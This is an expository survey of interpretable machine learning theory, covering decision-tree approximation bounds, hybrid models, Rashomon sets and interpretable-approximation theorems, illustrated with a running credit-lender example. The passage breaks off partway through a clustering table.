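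With ten relevant features, a decision tree needs 64 times as much data to halve its error, and with twenty it needs 2,048 times as much. The best possible method for additive data has an error on the order of s log(d/s)/n or s/n^(2/3), whichever is larger, so in large samples it needs only about 2.8 times as much data to halve its error, whether ten or twenty features are relevant. Such a method can use every example to estimate the curve for a single feature such as income, whereas a tree uses only the examples in one leaf. The bound for trees holds even for the best possible splits, so the weakness of trees here can't be caused by standard algorithms choosing splits greedily, one at a time, which is the usual explanation.

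In simulations from 2021 with 50 features, the standard tree algorithm CART came close to the theoretical rates when it used separate samples to choose splits and compute averages. Ordinary CART, which uses one sample for both, had half as much data and a higher error, but improved at a similar rate. Random forests, which average many trees, improved markedly faster, though still more slowly than the best possible method.

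The theorem places no limit on the size of the tree, and the trees that achieve the best rate are far too large to read. With ten relevant features and 10,000 examples, the rough calculation gives about 2,000 leaves. A tree of depth three does much worse. In the simplest of the simulations, f is the sum of ten independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is about 0.833. Each level of a tree can reduce that variance by at most 0.0625, so three levels account for at most 22.5% of it, however many examples there are.

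This cost comes from restricting the model to trees, not from requiring readability in general. A sum of one curve per feature can also be readable, and it has no approximation error for these data. The result also doesn't apply to the lender's original files, because their features are yes/no answers. A tree with finitely many leaves can represent any function of such answers exactly, and Tan and colleagues' bound for that case has a different form.

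### Models that are partly readable

In the constraint model, every classifier is either readable or not. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out disagreement about what is readable, and the possibility of judging readability one prediction at a time.

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) studies systems that combine a simple model, such as a rule list, with a black box. A gate sends each case to one or the other, and the share that the simple model handles is the system's transparency. A lender whose system has a transparency of 70% could give most applicants the actual rule behind their decision, but it would still owe the other 30% an explanation.

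Ferry and colleagues prove a generalisation bound for hybrid systems, assuming that finitely many are available and that one of them is perfect. When they plot the bound against transparency, it is tightest at an intermediate level. That level falls as the class of black boxes grows and rises as the data increase. They conclude that a hybrid might predict better than a black box alone.

The bound is weak evidence for that conclusion. At a transparency of zero, the hybrid is just the black box, and the ordinary finite-class argument limits the probability of a risk above ε to |H_c|·exp(−εm), where H_c is the class of black boxes. The hybrid formula adds 1 to this limit, which makes it useless as a limit on a probability. It is also useless at a transparency of one, for the same reason, so the bound would look best in the middle even if hybrids had no advantage. Ferry and colleagues describe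 the bound as loose and say that the best transparency has to be found by experiment. In their experiments, partly transparent hybrids matched or beat a standalone black box.

### Choosing the readable class after seeing the data

The condition that H_I must not depend on the training data is easy to break. Suppose the lender counts a rule as readable if it uses only three features, but its analysts pick the three after studying the files. If the three features were fixed in advance, there would be 256 possible rules and the margin would be 2.1 percentage points. But there are 1,140 ways to choose three features from twenty, and a correct count has to include the rules for every choice, which raises the margin to 2.9 points.

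Counting every class that the analysts might have chosen works here because there are few of them. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, point out that the combined class is often so rich that the bound becomes uninformative. They instead ask how much the class changes when one training example changes. A procedure for choosing classes is β-stable if, after the replacement of any one example, every model in the old class has a counterpart in the new class whose loss differs by at most β on every possible case. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the chosen class then satisfies

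R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2·Rad + (1 + 2βm)·√( ln(1/δ) / 2m ),

where Rad is a version of Rademacher complexity adapted to classes that vary with the sample, and R and R̂ are now average losses between 0 and 1.

With 10,000 files, the last term is 1.2 percentage points for a fixed class, where β is zero. It rises to 3.7 points if β is 1/m. If β is 0.01, it is about 246 points and the bound is vacuous. The bound is therefore useful only if the choice of class depends very little on any single applicant.

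This form of stability doesn't help with yes/no rules. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so if two rules disagree about an applicant, their losses for that applicant differ by 1. The class therefore has to contain the same rules whatever the data, unless β is at least 1, which makes the bound vacuous. The theorem is useful only for models with graded outputs, such as an estimated probability of default.

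One of Foster and colleagues' applications is distillation, in which the lender trains a complex model and then looks for a simpler one that stays close to it. The simple class can depend on the data through the complex model. But their proof assumes that when one training example changes, the difference between the old and new complex models belongs to the simple class. This assumption is implausible when the complex model is a neural network and the simple class consists of short trees.

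Dziugaite and colleagues left open the case where the class of readable models depends on the data, and suggested approaching it through stability. Later work has developed the theory mainly for deep networks. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) places a prior on whole sets of models instead of single ones. If the lender gave each standard of readability a weight before opening the files, its eventual choice of standard would loosen the error guarantee much as the choice of a rule does under the Occam bound.

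Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, find that almost all the recent bounds they review have the same form,

√( (complexity of the chosen set + its dependence on the data + log(1/δ)) / m ),

with constants left out. They consider the dependence term practically impossible to compute for the usual ways of training networks. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) replaces it with a stability condition, and recovers both the bounds for fixed classes and the older stability bounds for single models as special cases. However, the sets in this research are mostly the paths that networks take through their possible weights during training. Analysts who revise their idea of a readable model while looking at the files present a different problem, and these bounds don't address it directly.

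The lender can avoid the problem by splitting its files. If the analysts choose a class using 5,000 files and fit the model on the other 5,000, the choice of class does not depend on the files used for fitting. But the margin for trees of depth three then rises from 3.9 to 5.5 percentage points.

### What readability is for

Fazelpour accepts the constraint model as a description of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability but objects to drawing practical conclusions directly from it. People usually want interpretability as a means to safety, trust or better decisions, and a class of models defined by simplicity may not achieve those goals. He cites a 2019 study by Lu and colleagues in which people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them. In such a case, the lender could give up accuracy and also lose trust.

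The accuracy side of the trade-off has a similar weakness, because R(h) measures errors in predicting the recorded outcome. Fazelpour gives the example of a health-care system that used spending on patients as a stand-in for their medical needs. Spending was an especially unreliable measure of need for Black patients. A model that predicts spending more accurately is not necessarily better at finding the people who need care.

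He also argues that a model's accuracy can be the wrong measure when people make the final decision. Suppose a readable tree has a risk of 12% and a black box has a risk of 10%. If loan officers who understand the tree correct a quarter of its mistakes and introduce none of their own, their error rate is 9%. If they can't tell when the black box is wrong, their error rate with it stays at 10%. An update that is more accurate overall can cause the same problem if it fails in cases where the officers had learned to rely on the old model.

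The bounds remain correct in all these cases, but they apply only to the model. The officers might also overrule the tree when it is right, and the capacity of H_I does not limit how often they do. The lender would have to test the officers and the model together on new applications.

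## When many models are equally good

A lender loses little accuracy by insisting on a readable model if some readable model predicts almost as well as the best model of any kind. Generalisation bounds can't show in advance whether such a model exists. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) use the number of models that perform about equally well as a clue. They argue that if a class contains a great many good models, at least one of them may be simple.

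The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this abundance of good models in 2001. He called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

### Counting the good models

A Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error is within a small tolerance θ of the best. If ĥ is the rule in H with the lowest training error, the set is

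{ h in H : R̂(h) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + θ }.

The Rashomon ratio is the number of rules in this set divided by the number of rules in H. For an infinite class, Semenova and colleagues use volumes instead of counts.

Suppose the lender uses only two features, and its 10,000 files fall into four groups.

| Applicants | Files | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment, rents | 1,000 | 600 |
| Missed a payment, doesn't rent | 1,000 | 520 |
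| No missed payment, rents | 3,000 | 200 |
| No missed payment, doesn't rent | 5,000 | 120 |

A rule predicts repayment or default for each of the four groups, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. The best rule predicts default for everyone who missed a payment and repayment for everyone else, and it is wrong on 1,200 files. Changing the prediction for non-renters who missed a payment adds only 40 errors, and changing it for renters who missed one adds 200. Changing it for either of the other two groups adds at least 2,600.

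With a tolerance of three percentage points, or 300 errors, four rules are near-optimal and the ratio is 25%. They predict default for everyone who missed a payment (12.0% error), only the renters among them (12.4%), only the non-renters among them (14.0%), or nobody (14.4%). The last rule, "always repay", is the simplest possible.

Researchers define the set differently depending on their purpose. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recommends measuring error on held-out cases, which matters when a class is very flexible. If H contains a lookup table that makes no mistakes on the files, a tolerance of three points excludes every rule with a training error above 3%. All four rules above would be excluded, even if no rule in H had a lower risk.

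### From many good models to a simple one

Let H be a complex class and H_I a simpler class inside it. For yes/no rules, the distance between two rules can be the share of applicants for whom they disagree. A ball of radius δ is the set of all rules in H within distance δ of a central rule. The existence argument assumes that the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, and that every rule in the Rashomon set is within δ of a member of H_I.

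The simple rule closest to the ball's centre must then lie inside the ball. The whole ball is in the Rashomon set, so this rule has an error at most θ above the best. If several such balls fit in the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set contains at least one simple rule for each ball.

In the lender's example, let H_I contain only the two constant rules. "Always repay" differs from the best rule on 2,000 files, so it lies within a distance of 20%. The ball of that radius around the best rule contains exactly the four near-optimal rules, so the argument's conclusion that a constant rule is near-optimal is correct.

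Part of this follows without any Rashomon set. If a rule disagrees with the best one for 1% of applicants, its error can be at most one percentage point higher. By the same reasoning, a rule that disagrees for 20% of applicants, as "always repay" does, could be up to 20 points worse. It is only 2.4 points worse because the outcomes in the disputed groups are almost evenly split. A large Rashomon set matters because even a crude approximation can then be accurate enough.

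The generalisation gap of the simple rule depends on H_I, not on H. Suppose the best tree of depth ten has a risk of 5% and some tree of depth three comes within one percentage point of it. With 10,000 files, a lender that searches only the shallow trees is guaranteed a risk of at most 13.8%, compared with 91.9% if it searches the deep ones. However, this requires a shallow tree with near-optimal risk, not just near-optimal training error. Semenova and colleagues concede that nobody can examine the set of models with near-optimal risk, so they work mostly with training error.

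In experiments from 2022, large Rashomon sets tended to occur when most learning methods performed similarly, and accurate simple models existed in those cases. The researchers therefore suggest an easy test, in which the lender runs several different algorithms. If all of them do about equally well without overfitting, a search for a simple model may be worth the effort.

Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* gives an early example from credit scoring. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac, found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Similar performance is only suggestive, though, because algorithms can also perform alike when they have all found the same complicated pattern.

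### Noise as an explanation

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that many data sets would have large Rashomon ratios because their outcomes are noisy. For example, two borrowers with identical answers may have different outcomes because one loses a job. Noise worsens generalisation, which leads analysts to choose simpler model classes, and this results in a larger ratio.

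It starts with a theorem about variance. Suppose a rule has risk r, and chance reverses each outcome with probability ρ, which is below one half. The rule's risk becomes

r + ρ(1 − 2r).

A yes/no error with probability r has variance r(1 − r), which grows as r approaches one half. If r is 5% and noise flips each label with probability ρ = 10%, the error probability rises to 14% and the variance rises from 0.048 to 0.120. Semenova and colleagues prove that variance also rises under some less uniform kinds of noise.

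They then prove a bound that depends on this variance. Let T be the set of rules in a finite class with near-optimal risk, and let σ² be the largest variance of the error among them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in T satisfies

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ (2/(3m))·ln(|T|/δ) + √( (2σ²/m)·ln(|T|/δ) ).

If T contains a million trees with a risk of at most 5%, the lender's 10,000 files give a margin of 1.4 percentage points. If the noise raises their risk to 14% and T stays the same size, the margin is 2.1 points. The margin is an upper limit on the gap, so a larger margin doesn't prove that the gap itself is larger.

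The next step is about what analysts do, so it can only be observed. An analyst who sees a model do much worse on held-out data than on its training data usually tries a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four real data sets, using the tree algorithm CART with cross-validation. Cross-validation repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. As they added noise, it selected shallower trees.

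The final step is that good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. Suppose the lender adds a third feature, whether an application arrived on an even-numbered day, which splits each of the four groups into halves with the same default rate. This gives eight groups and 256 rules. The lender can change its predictions for any or all of the four groups of applicants who missed a payment without adding more than 240 errors, so 16 rules are near-optimal. The number of good rules has risen from 4 to 16, but the ratio has fallen from 25% to 6.25%.

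Semenova and colleagues prove a result of this kind for full decision trees on yes/no features. The ratio is smaller at depth d + 1 than at depth d if there are fewer than 2^(2^d) features and two further conditions hold:

- In every near-optimal tree, each end point classifies at least θm more files correctly than incorrectly.
- There are at least d features so uninformative that no model using them alone is near-optimal.

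They consider the two conditions typical in practice, but the requirement on end points can't hold for large trees. With a tolerance of 1%, each end point needs a surplus of 1% of the files, so a tree can have at most 100 end points, but a full tree of depth seven has 128. Their experiments suggest that the pattern also holds where the theorem doesn't apply. On 14 data sets, the ratio fell as trees deepened from one level to seven.

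A larger ratio in a simpler class is still weak evidence that an even simpler model exists. If the lender drops the even-numbered-day feature, the ratio rises from 6.25% to 25%, but only because this removes a larger share of the bad rules than of the good ones. "Always repay" was already near-optimal before the feature was dropped. In their slides for the paper, Semenova and colleagues write that noise "leads to" larger ratios, but only that larger ratios "correlate with" the existence of simpler models.

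Noise also has a more direct effect that doesn't depend on the analyst. If chance reverses 10% of outcomes, every difference between two rules' risks shrinks by a fifth, so a rule that was 2 points worse than the best is now 1.6 points worse. If the tolerance on risk stays fixed, every near-optimal rule remains near-optimal and others may become so. In the extreme case where a coin toss decides every outcome, there is nothing to learn, so every rule, simple or complex, is wrong half the time and the ratio is 100%.

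Semenova and colleagues prove that adding noise to the features increases the ratio for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients. For decision trees, they rely on experiments with 12 data sets, where the number of near-optimal trees of depth four rose on average when up to 25% of labels were reversed. They acknowledge that most of the support for the link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes from experiments rather than tight theoretical bounds.

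The effect may also have sources other than noise. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) focuses on the choices developers make when they design a model. For example, two teams at the same bank could prepare the same files differently and end up with different models of similar accuracy.

### The Occam dilemma

Breiman believed that accurate models generally had to be complex, and he called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. Rudin argues that Breiman's own Rashomon effect removes the dilemma. Her 2025 version of the argument requires that the data be noisy enough to produce many good models and that a simple model class be able to approximate the complex one well.

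Rudin also thinks Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow. He seems to have meant linear models and the trees that CART builds greedily, one split at a time. She counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as an optimised tree or a sum of one curve per feature. A linear model that includes age must raise or lower its prediction by the same amount for every extra year, whereas a curve can fall and then level off, as the risk of reoffending does.

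The requirement of a good approximation matters a lot, because noise doesn't make a badly chosen simple class fit well. The additive data that Tan and colleagues studied are noisy, yet shallow trees still fit them poorly.

A large Rashomon set also does not guarantee that a simple rule will be as accurate as the best one. Any rule in the set can have an error up to θ higher than the best rule's, so the argument shows only that the loss in accuracy is no larger than θ. A lender that sets a tolerance of three percentage points to include the rule "always repay" accepts an error of 14.4% instead of 12%. That rule approves every applicant, so it cannot help the lender decide whom to refuse.

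### Finding a simple model, and counting the others

A proof that a simple model exists doesn't necessarily provide a way to find it. Finding the best sparse model is generally NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Rudin replies that modern solvers can find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets, and can list all the good ones. If a quarter of the models in a class are near-optimal, picking models at random will also find a good one within a few tries, but that model may be complicated.

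The ratio depends on whether the lender counts trees or distinct rules. The lender's two original features allow 128 full trees of depth two, and different trees can make identical predictions. Eighteen of the 128 express the rule "always repay". Counting trees raises the ratio from 25% to 31%, although the files and the available predictions are the same.

Irrelevant features have a much larger effect. Adding a second one lowers the ratio to 0.4%, but "always repay" is as accurate as before, so a small ratio doesn't show that simple models are inaccurate. The existence argument can also fail. After the lender adds the even-numbered-day feature, a ball of radius 20% around the best rule includes a rule that predicts default for half of the renters with no missed payment. That rule makes 1,300 extra errors, so the ball no longer fits inside the Rashomon set.

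A large ratio doesn't guarantee an accurate, readable model either. If the lender's class consists of ten neural networks from other banks, all equally good, the ratio is 100% but none of them is readable. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that a simple class approximates the complex one, but we can't tell from the ratio whether that assumption is true.

### Images and other low-noise tasks

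Rudin limits her claim to problems with noisy outcomes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) also focuses on noisy tabular data. Image recognition is different because the picture largely determines the correct label. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in such problems, and that complex neural networks dominate them.

She puts language in the same category, which is harder to defend. The words so far in a text don't determine the next one, so predicting it is a noisy problem by her definition. But large neural networks predict it much better than simple models do. Outcomes can be random and still follow a complicated pattern that only a complicated model captures.

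*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) shows that image recognition also has many equally good models, at least among prototypical-part networks. In these models, a neural network called the backbone first turns an image into numbers. The model then compares regions of the image with stored examples called prototypes, such as a particular bird's wing. A final layer adds up the weighted similarities to classify the image.

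Finding every good network of this type is intractable. Donnelly and colleagues therefore train one network, fix its backbone and prototypes, and vary only the weights w of the final layer. If w* is the best set of weights, ℓ(w*) its penalised training loss and θ the largest loss they will accept, the good weights are approximately those that satisfy

(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − ℓ(w*)),

where H is here the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w*. This region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions. To remove a prototype, a user sets its weight to zero, which amounts to slicing through the ellipsoid with a plane. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, no good model in the set can do without that prototype.

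Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets (birds, cars and dogs), with six backbones each. Once they had a trained network, computing the set took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, one after another, and test accuracy stayed about the same. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight on a quite different one, so the new model performed similarly but reached its predictions in a different way.

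This only partly solves the problem of low-noise tasks. All the models in the set share a backbone that nobody can interpret, and the experiments don't show that a small model could replace it. But a doctor who distrusts a prototype in a skin-cancer model can ask for an equally accurate model without it and get one in seconds, if the set contains one.

### Equally good models with conflicting reasons

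Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who rents and has missed a payment. Owning a home would have changed the decision if the lender used the rule that predicts default only for renters who missed a payment, but not if it used the rule that predicts default after any missed payment. The two rules differ in error by 0.4 percentage points. Both are readable and each is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself, but the applicant would draw different conclusions from them about whether buying a home would help.

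Some applicants receive different decisions as well as different reasons. A homeowner who missed a payment gets a loan under one rule but not the other. If the lender rejects the homeowner, it can't defend that decision by accuracy alone, because a rule that is almost as accurate would have approved the loan. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, look for ways to use the freedom to choose among equally accurate models while addressing how hard it is to justify the choice.

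Noise leaves more room for such conflicts. Semenova and colleagues consider all the distinct patterns of predictions that near-optimal models make on the files. If e is the lowest training error plus the tolerance, two patterns drawn at random disagree, on average, for at most a share

2e(1 − e) + 2θ

of the files. With a tolerance of one point, the limit is 7.8% when the best rule errs on 2% of the files and 24.6% when it errs on 12%. The actual disagreement can be much lower, but the noise that makes a simple model competitive may also make the choice of model more arbitrary.

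One response is to report how much the reasons vary. In 2019 Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed model class reliance, which measures the range of a feature's importance across the good models in a class. The lender could compute a simple version by counting how often changing an applicant's answer about renting would change the prediction. This never happens under the rule that uses only missed payments, but it happens for 20% of applicants under the rule that refuses only renters who missed a payment. With a range from 0 to 20%, the lender can't tell from its files whether renting matters.

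In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) proposes collecting a set of explanations instead of relying on one. The explanations in this set, called a Rashomon explanation set, have similar fidelity and are about equally useful to a model that uses them to make predictions. Fidelity here means how well an explanation reflects the true relationships in the data, not how closely it matches a particular model. By that standard, the lender's two rules can't both be right about renting, even though each is a perfect description of itself.

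To motivate the idea, Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula with four independent features and trained five kinds of model on them. The models all had low error, but SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, gave somewhat different results for each. The formula implies an average contribution of 31.25 points for credit history, while the estimates ranged from 27.7 to 35.4. The disagreement was mild, since all five models had the same top two features in the same order and only the two least important, whose true contributions were 24 and 25, changed places. Correlated features can cause much sharper disagreements, because a model can use one in place of another with little loss of accuracy.

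Li also proves that a simplified explanation can fail when the population changes. Suppose that predictions based on the explanation have an average loss within ε of the true model's, but that in some group of cases their loss is higher by at least d. If the population shifts so that a fraction λ of it comes from that group and the rest from the old population, the explanation's excess loss is at least

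λd − ε.

For example, if ε is 1 point, d is 30 points and λ is 20%, the excess is at least 5 points. A recession could have this effect on the lender by bringing in many more applicants of an unusual kind.

Li responds by combining the whole set into a final explanation. He builds the set with a system of language-model agents that write explanations, make predictions from them and revise the instructions when the explanations and predictions are inconsistent. He reports better accuracy and better explanations than competing methods on customer churn, clinical survival and clicks on a live-streaming platform. But the combined explanation is still a single explanation, so the theorem also applies to it if it is wrong about some group. Because a language model makes the predictions, their accuracy doesn't show that the model reached them the way the explanation describes.

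## When a complex classifier can be matched by a small decision tree

Semenova and colleagues' argument that a large Rashomon set contains a simple model assumes that every good complex model has a simple one close to it. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study when a small decision tree can closely approximate a complex model. They start with a fixed classifier c, such as the lender's black box, and a class H of simple yes/no questions, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds a certain amount. They work out how deep a tree built from questions in H must be to imitate c.

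For applicants drawn from a distribution P, a tree's error is the rate at which it disagrees with the black box c, or one minus its fidelity. This error does not depend on true outcomes, but when it is small, the tree's risk is close to the black box's, which makes it possible to certify a black box through a surrogate.

### The three cases

Bressan and colleagues define three properties, each stronger than the one before:

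- c is approximable by H if, for every distribution P and every ε > 0, some finite tree has an error of at most ε.
- c is interpretable by H if one function f(ε) limits the depth for all distributions. For every P, a tree of depth at most f(ε) must achieve an error of at most ε once ε is small enough, and how small may depend on P.
- c is uniformly interpretable by H if one such limit holds for every P and every ε, with no exceptions.

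Many speeds seem possible here. The depth might grow with the logarithm of 1/ε, in proportion to 1/ε, or faster still. But Bressan and colleagues prove that when H has finite VC dimension, exactly one of three cases holds:

1. c is not approximable. Under some distribution, trees of every depth have an error above some fixed level.
2. c is approximable but not interpretable. Accurate trees exist for every distribution, but no function of ε limits their depth.
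3. c is uniformly interpretable at constant depth. There is a number κ such that, for every distribution and every ε, some tree of depth at most κ has an error of at most ε.

They illustrate the cases with a ball, which in two dimensions is a disc. Suppose each applicant is a point on a chart, and the lender's black box approves those within a distance of 1 of the centre.

First, let H contain only vertical lines, so that every question is about the horizontal coordinate. The points (0, 0) and (0, 2) have the same horizontal coordinate, but only the first is inside the disc. Every tree gives both points the same label, so if half the applicants are at each point, the error is at least 50%.

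Next, let H contain all straight lines. A tree can now divide the chart into small polygons and approximate the disc as closely as the lender likes, but no single depth is enough for every distribution of applicants. Bressan and colleagues consider applicants concentrated in an ever thinner ring around the disc's edge. A straight line follows a circle only along a short arc, so a thinner ring requires more lines and therefore a deeper tree.

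Finally, suppose no applicant's distance from the centre is between 1 and 1.1. A regular octagon drawn tightly around the disc has its corners at a distance of 1.08, so its whole edge lies in the empty gap. A tree that checks the eight sides in turn makes no mistakes under any distribution with this gap, so the constant is at most eight. If the gap were only 0.01 wide, a regular polygon would need 23 sides to fit within it. In higher dimensions, the number of questions depends on the dimension and the width of the gap.

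### Why there is nothing in between

The proof relies on a weak guarantee, an error rate somewhat below 50%, such as 40%. Suppose that c is approximable. Either some fixed depth d brings the error down to 40% under every distribution, or no fixed depth does.

If no fixed depth is enough, then for every depth there is a distribution under which all trees of that depth have an error above 40%. A mixture of these distributions can refute any proposed limit f(ε) on the depth needed for an error of at most ε. The nth distribution in the mixture has weight 2^(−n) and is chosen so that an error of 40% takes a depth greater than f(0.4 · 2^(−n)). A tree with an error of at most 0.4 · 2^(−n) under the mixture has an error of at most 40% under the nth distribution, so its depth must exceed f(0.4 · 2^(−n)). The proposed limit therefore fails for arbitrarily small values of ε, which is the second case.

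Suppose that, for some depth d, every distribution over applicants has a tree of depth d with an error of at most 40%. Boosting can then combine many of these weak trees into an accurate one. For any finite group U of applicants, imagine a game in which one player chooses a distribution over U and the other replies with a tree of depth d. The second player can always keep the error to at most 40%. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player could instead commit in advance to a random mixture of trees that is wrong about each applicant with probability at most 40%. At least 60% of the mixture is then right about each applicant, so a weighted vote makes no mistakes on U.

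The mixture may contain an enormous number of trees, so the next step is to draw a sample of r trees from it. Because H has finite VC dimension, so does the class of trees of depth d. Uniform convergence, which makes sample averages close to true averages for a whole class at once, then implies that for some r the vote of the sampled trees is still right about everyone in U. This r depends on the class of trees and the 40% figure but not on the size of U.

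A single decision tree can compute the majority vote of r trees, each of depth at most d. We can build it by replacing every leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, then every leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on. Each final leaf gets the label that most of the r trees output along the path to it. The combined tree has depth at most r·d.

The proof then uses uniform convergence a second time, to extend the result from U to the distribution P. If U is a large enough sample from P, every tree of depth r·d has an error on U within ε of its error under P. The voting tree makes no errors on U, so its error under P is at most ε. A smaller ε requires a larger U but not a deeper tree.

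If H has infinite VC dimension, this argument no longer gives a fixed r. Bressan and colleagues instead grow one tree in rounds. At every end point they attach a tree of depth d that does slightly better than guessing on the applicants who reach that point, after reweighting them so that both labels are equally common. If γ is the gap between 50% and the error in the weak guarantee, a depth of

(d / 2γ²) · ln(1/(2ε))

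is enough. With d = 3 and γ = 0.1, this is about 345 levels for an error of 5% and 587 for an error of 1%. In the third case, depth therefore grows at most logarithmically for these classes. Bressan and colleagues left open whether a constant depth would be enough here too.

### How large the constant can be

The theorem guarantees that a constant exists, but the constant may be large. Each of the lender's applicants answers 20 yes/no questions, so a tree with 20 levels can reproduce any black box on these features exactly. Every such black box is therefore in the third case, although the tree may have a million leaves.

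The constant in the proof can be even larger. Suppose trees of depth three can always bring the error down to 40%. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, a vote among 700 such trees can correctly classify all 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. Joining these trees gives one tree with up to 2,100 levels, nearly all of which repeat earlier questions.

Bressan and colleagues also show that, when there are countably many possible applicants, the classifiers in the third case are exactly those that can be built by joining finitely many questions with "and", "or" and "not", where each question is in H or is a limit of questions in H. These classifiers were already finite trees in the chosen language or a slight extension of it, so the theorem doesn't show that complicated classifiers can usually be replaced by simple ones.

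The choice of language therefore matters a great deal. For example, a black box might refuse everyone who has ever missed a payment, while each question in H asks whether the applicant has missed exactly i payments, where i is at least 1. If half the applicants have missed none and the rest are spread evenly between 1 and 1,000, a tree of depth 100 can test for only 100 of those values, so its error is at least 45%. The same bound holds for a tree of any fixed depth if the range is wide enough, so this is the second case.

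If the questions are instead whether the applicant has missed between 1 and n payments, one question is enough for any distribution and any error rate, which is the third case. The lender has to use a larger n to get more accuracy. The constant limits the depth of the tree, but the tree can change with ε.

The same three cases hold for many other measures of complexity, such as the size of a logical circuit. But the theorem covers only whether a small tree exists. Bressan and colleagues do not consider how many examples or how much computing time it takes to find one, and finding small representations can be very hard.

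### Depth bounds from margins

In the disc example, an empty gap around the boundary made a constant depth possible. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) derives explicit bounds from such gaps for ordinary decision trees, which test one feature at a time.

Suppose applicants are described by d features, each ranging from −1 to 1, and any two applicants with different labels differ by at least 2r in some feature. If the labels are a black box's decisions, very similar applicants always get the same decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that some tree of depth at most 6d/r labels every applicant correctly. The proof cuts each feature's range into intervals about r wide. This bound doesn't depend on the number of applicants, but it is 1,200 for 20 features and r = 0.1.

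Separation alone can't guarantee a small tree. Suppose a black box refuses an applicant whenever the number of "yes" answers to 20 questions is odd. If the answers are coded as 1 and −1, any two different sets of answers differ by 2 in some feature, so r has its largest possible value, 1. But if all sets of answers are equally common, a path that leaves out even one question gives no information about the decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that a tree with 60% accuracy must have a size of at least 0.1 · 2²⁰, or about 105,000.

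They get much smaller trees by assuming that the black box is roughly a weighted sum of the features. Let w be the weights, with absolute values that add up to 1, and let y be the decision, coded as 1 or −1. The data have a linear margin of γ if

y(w · x) ≥ γ

for every applicant. In that case, under any distribution, a single question about one feature is right for about (1 + γ)/2 of applicants or more.

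We can prove this by choosing a question at random. We first reverse the sign of any feature with a negative weight, then pick feature i with probability wᵢ and a threshold uniformly at random between −1 and 1. An applicant's value xᵢ is above the threshold with probability (1 + xᵢ)/2. Averaging over the choice of feature gives (1 + w·x)/2, which is at least (1 + γ)/2 for applicants with y = 1. By the same calculation, the value is below the threshold with at least that probability for applicants with y = −1. A random question is therefore right about each applicant with probability at least (1 + γ)/2, so some question must be right about at least that share of applicants.

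This is the weak guarantee from Bressan and colleagues' proof, with trees of depth one and an advantage of γ/2. Their boosting bound then gives a depth of

(2/γ²) · ln(1/(2ε)),

however many features there are. For an error of 5%, a margin of 0.33 gives about 42 levels and a margin of 0.1 gives about 460.

Margins that large are uncommon. In tests on 13 data sets in 2021, Moshkovitz and colleagues had to remove up to 35% of the examples to make the data linearly separable. Even then, the margin was above 0.1 in only four data sets. The largest was 0.33, in a bank's marketing data and in the FICO credit data. The FICO data have 17 yes/no features, so no tree needs more than 17 levels, which is already below the bound of 42. The labels in these tests were real outcomes, though, and noise makes some real data inseparable. A black box's decisions would be free of that noise.

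The same assumption gives a more readable model if the lender accepts a scorecard instead of a tree. Moshkovitz and colleagues' algorithm produces one with on the order of ln(1/ε)/γ² conditions, each worth one point. Written out as a tree, such a scorecard could have exponentially many branches. In a 2021 test on census data, their scorecards averaged six conditions and were 81% accurate, while standard trees averaged 414 questions and were 83% accurate. But the restriction to simple sums can greatly reduce accuracy. On data about cars, the scorecards were only 77% accurate, while the trees were 97% accurate.

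### The price of a threshold tree in clustering

Researchers know fairly precisely how much worse a clustering can get when a small tree assigns the groups. A clustering algorithm sorts unlabelled cases into k groups, each with a centre. The k-medians objective adds up the absolute differences between each case and its group's centre across all features, and the k-means objective adds up the squared differences. In the best clustering, a case's group can depend on all its features at once.

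In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020) asked how much the clustering cost rises when a threshold tree must define the clusters. Each split in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, and each of the k leaves is one cluster. The price of explainability is the largest ratio, over all data sets, of the cost of the best such tree to the cost of the best unrestricted clustering.

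In a small version of one of their examples, a lender has six customers and codes each one's income, savings and time in current job as 1 for high, 0 for medium and −1 for low.

| Customer | Income | Savings | Time in job |
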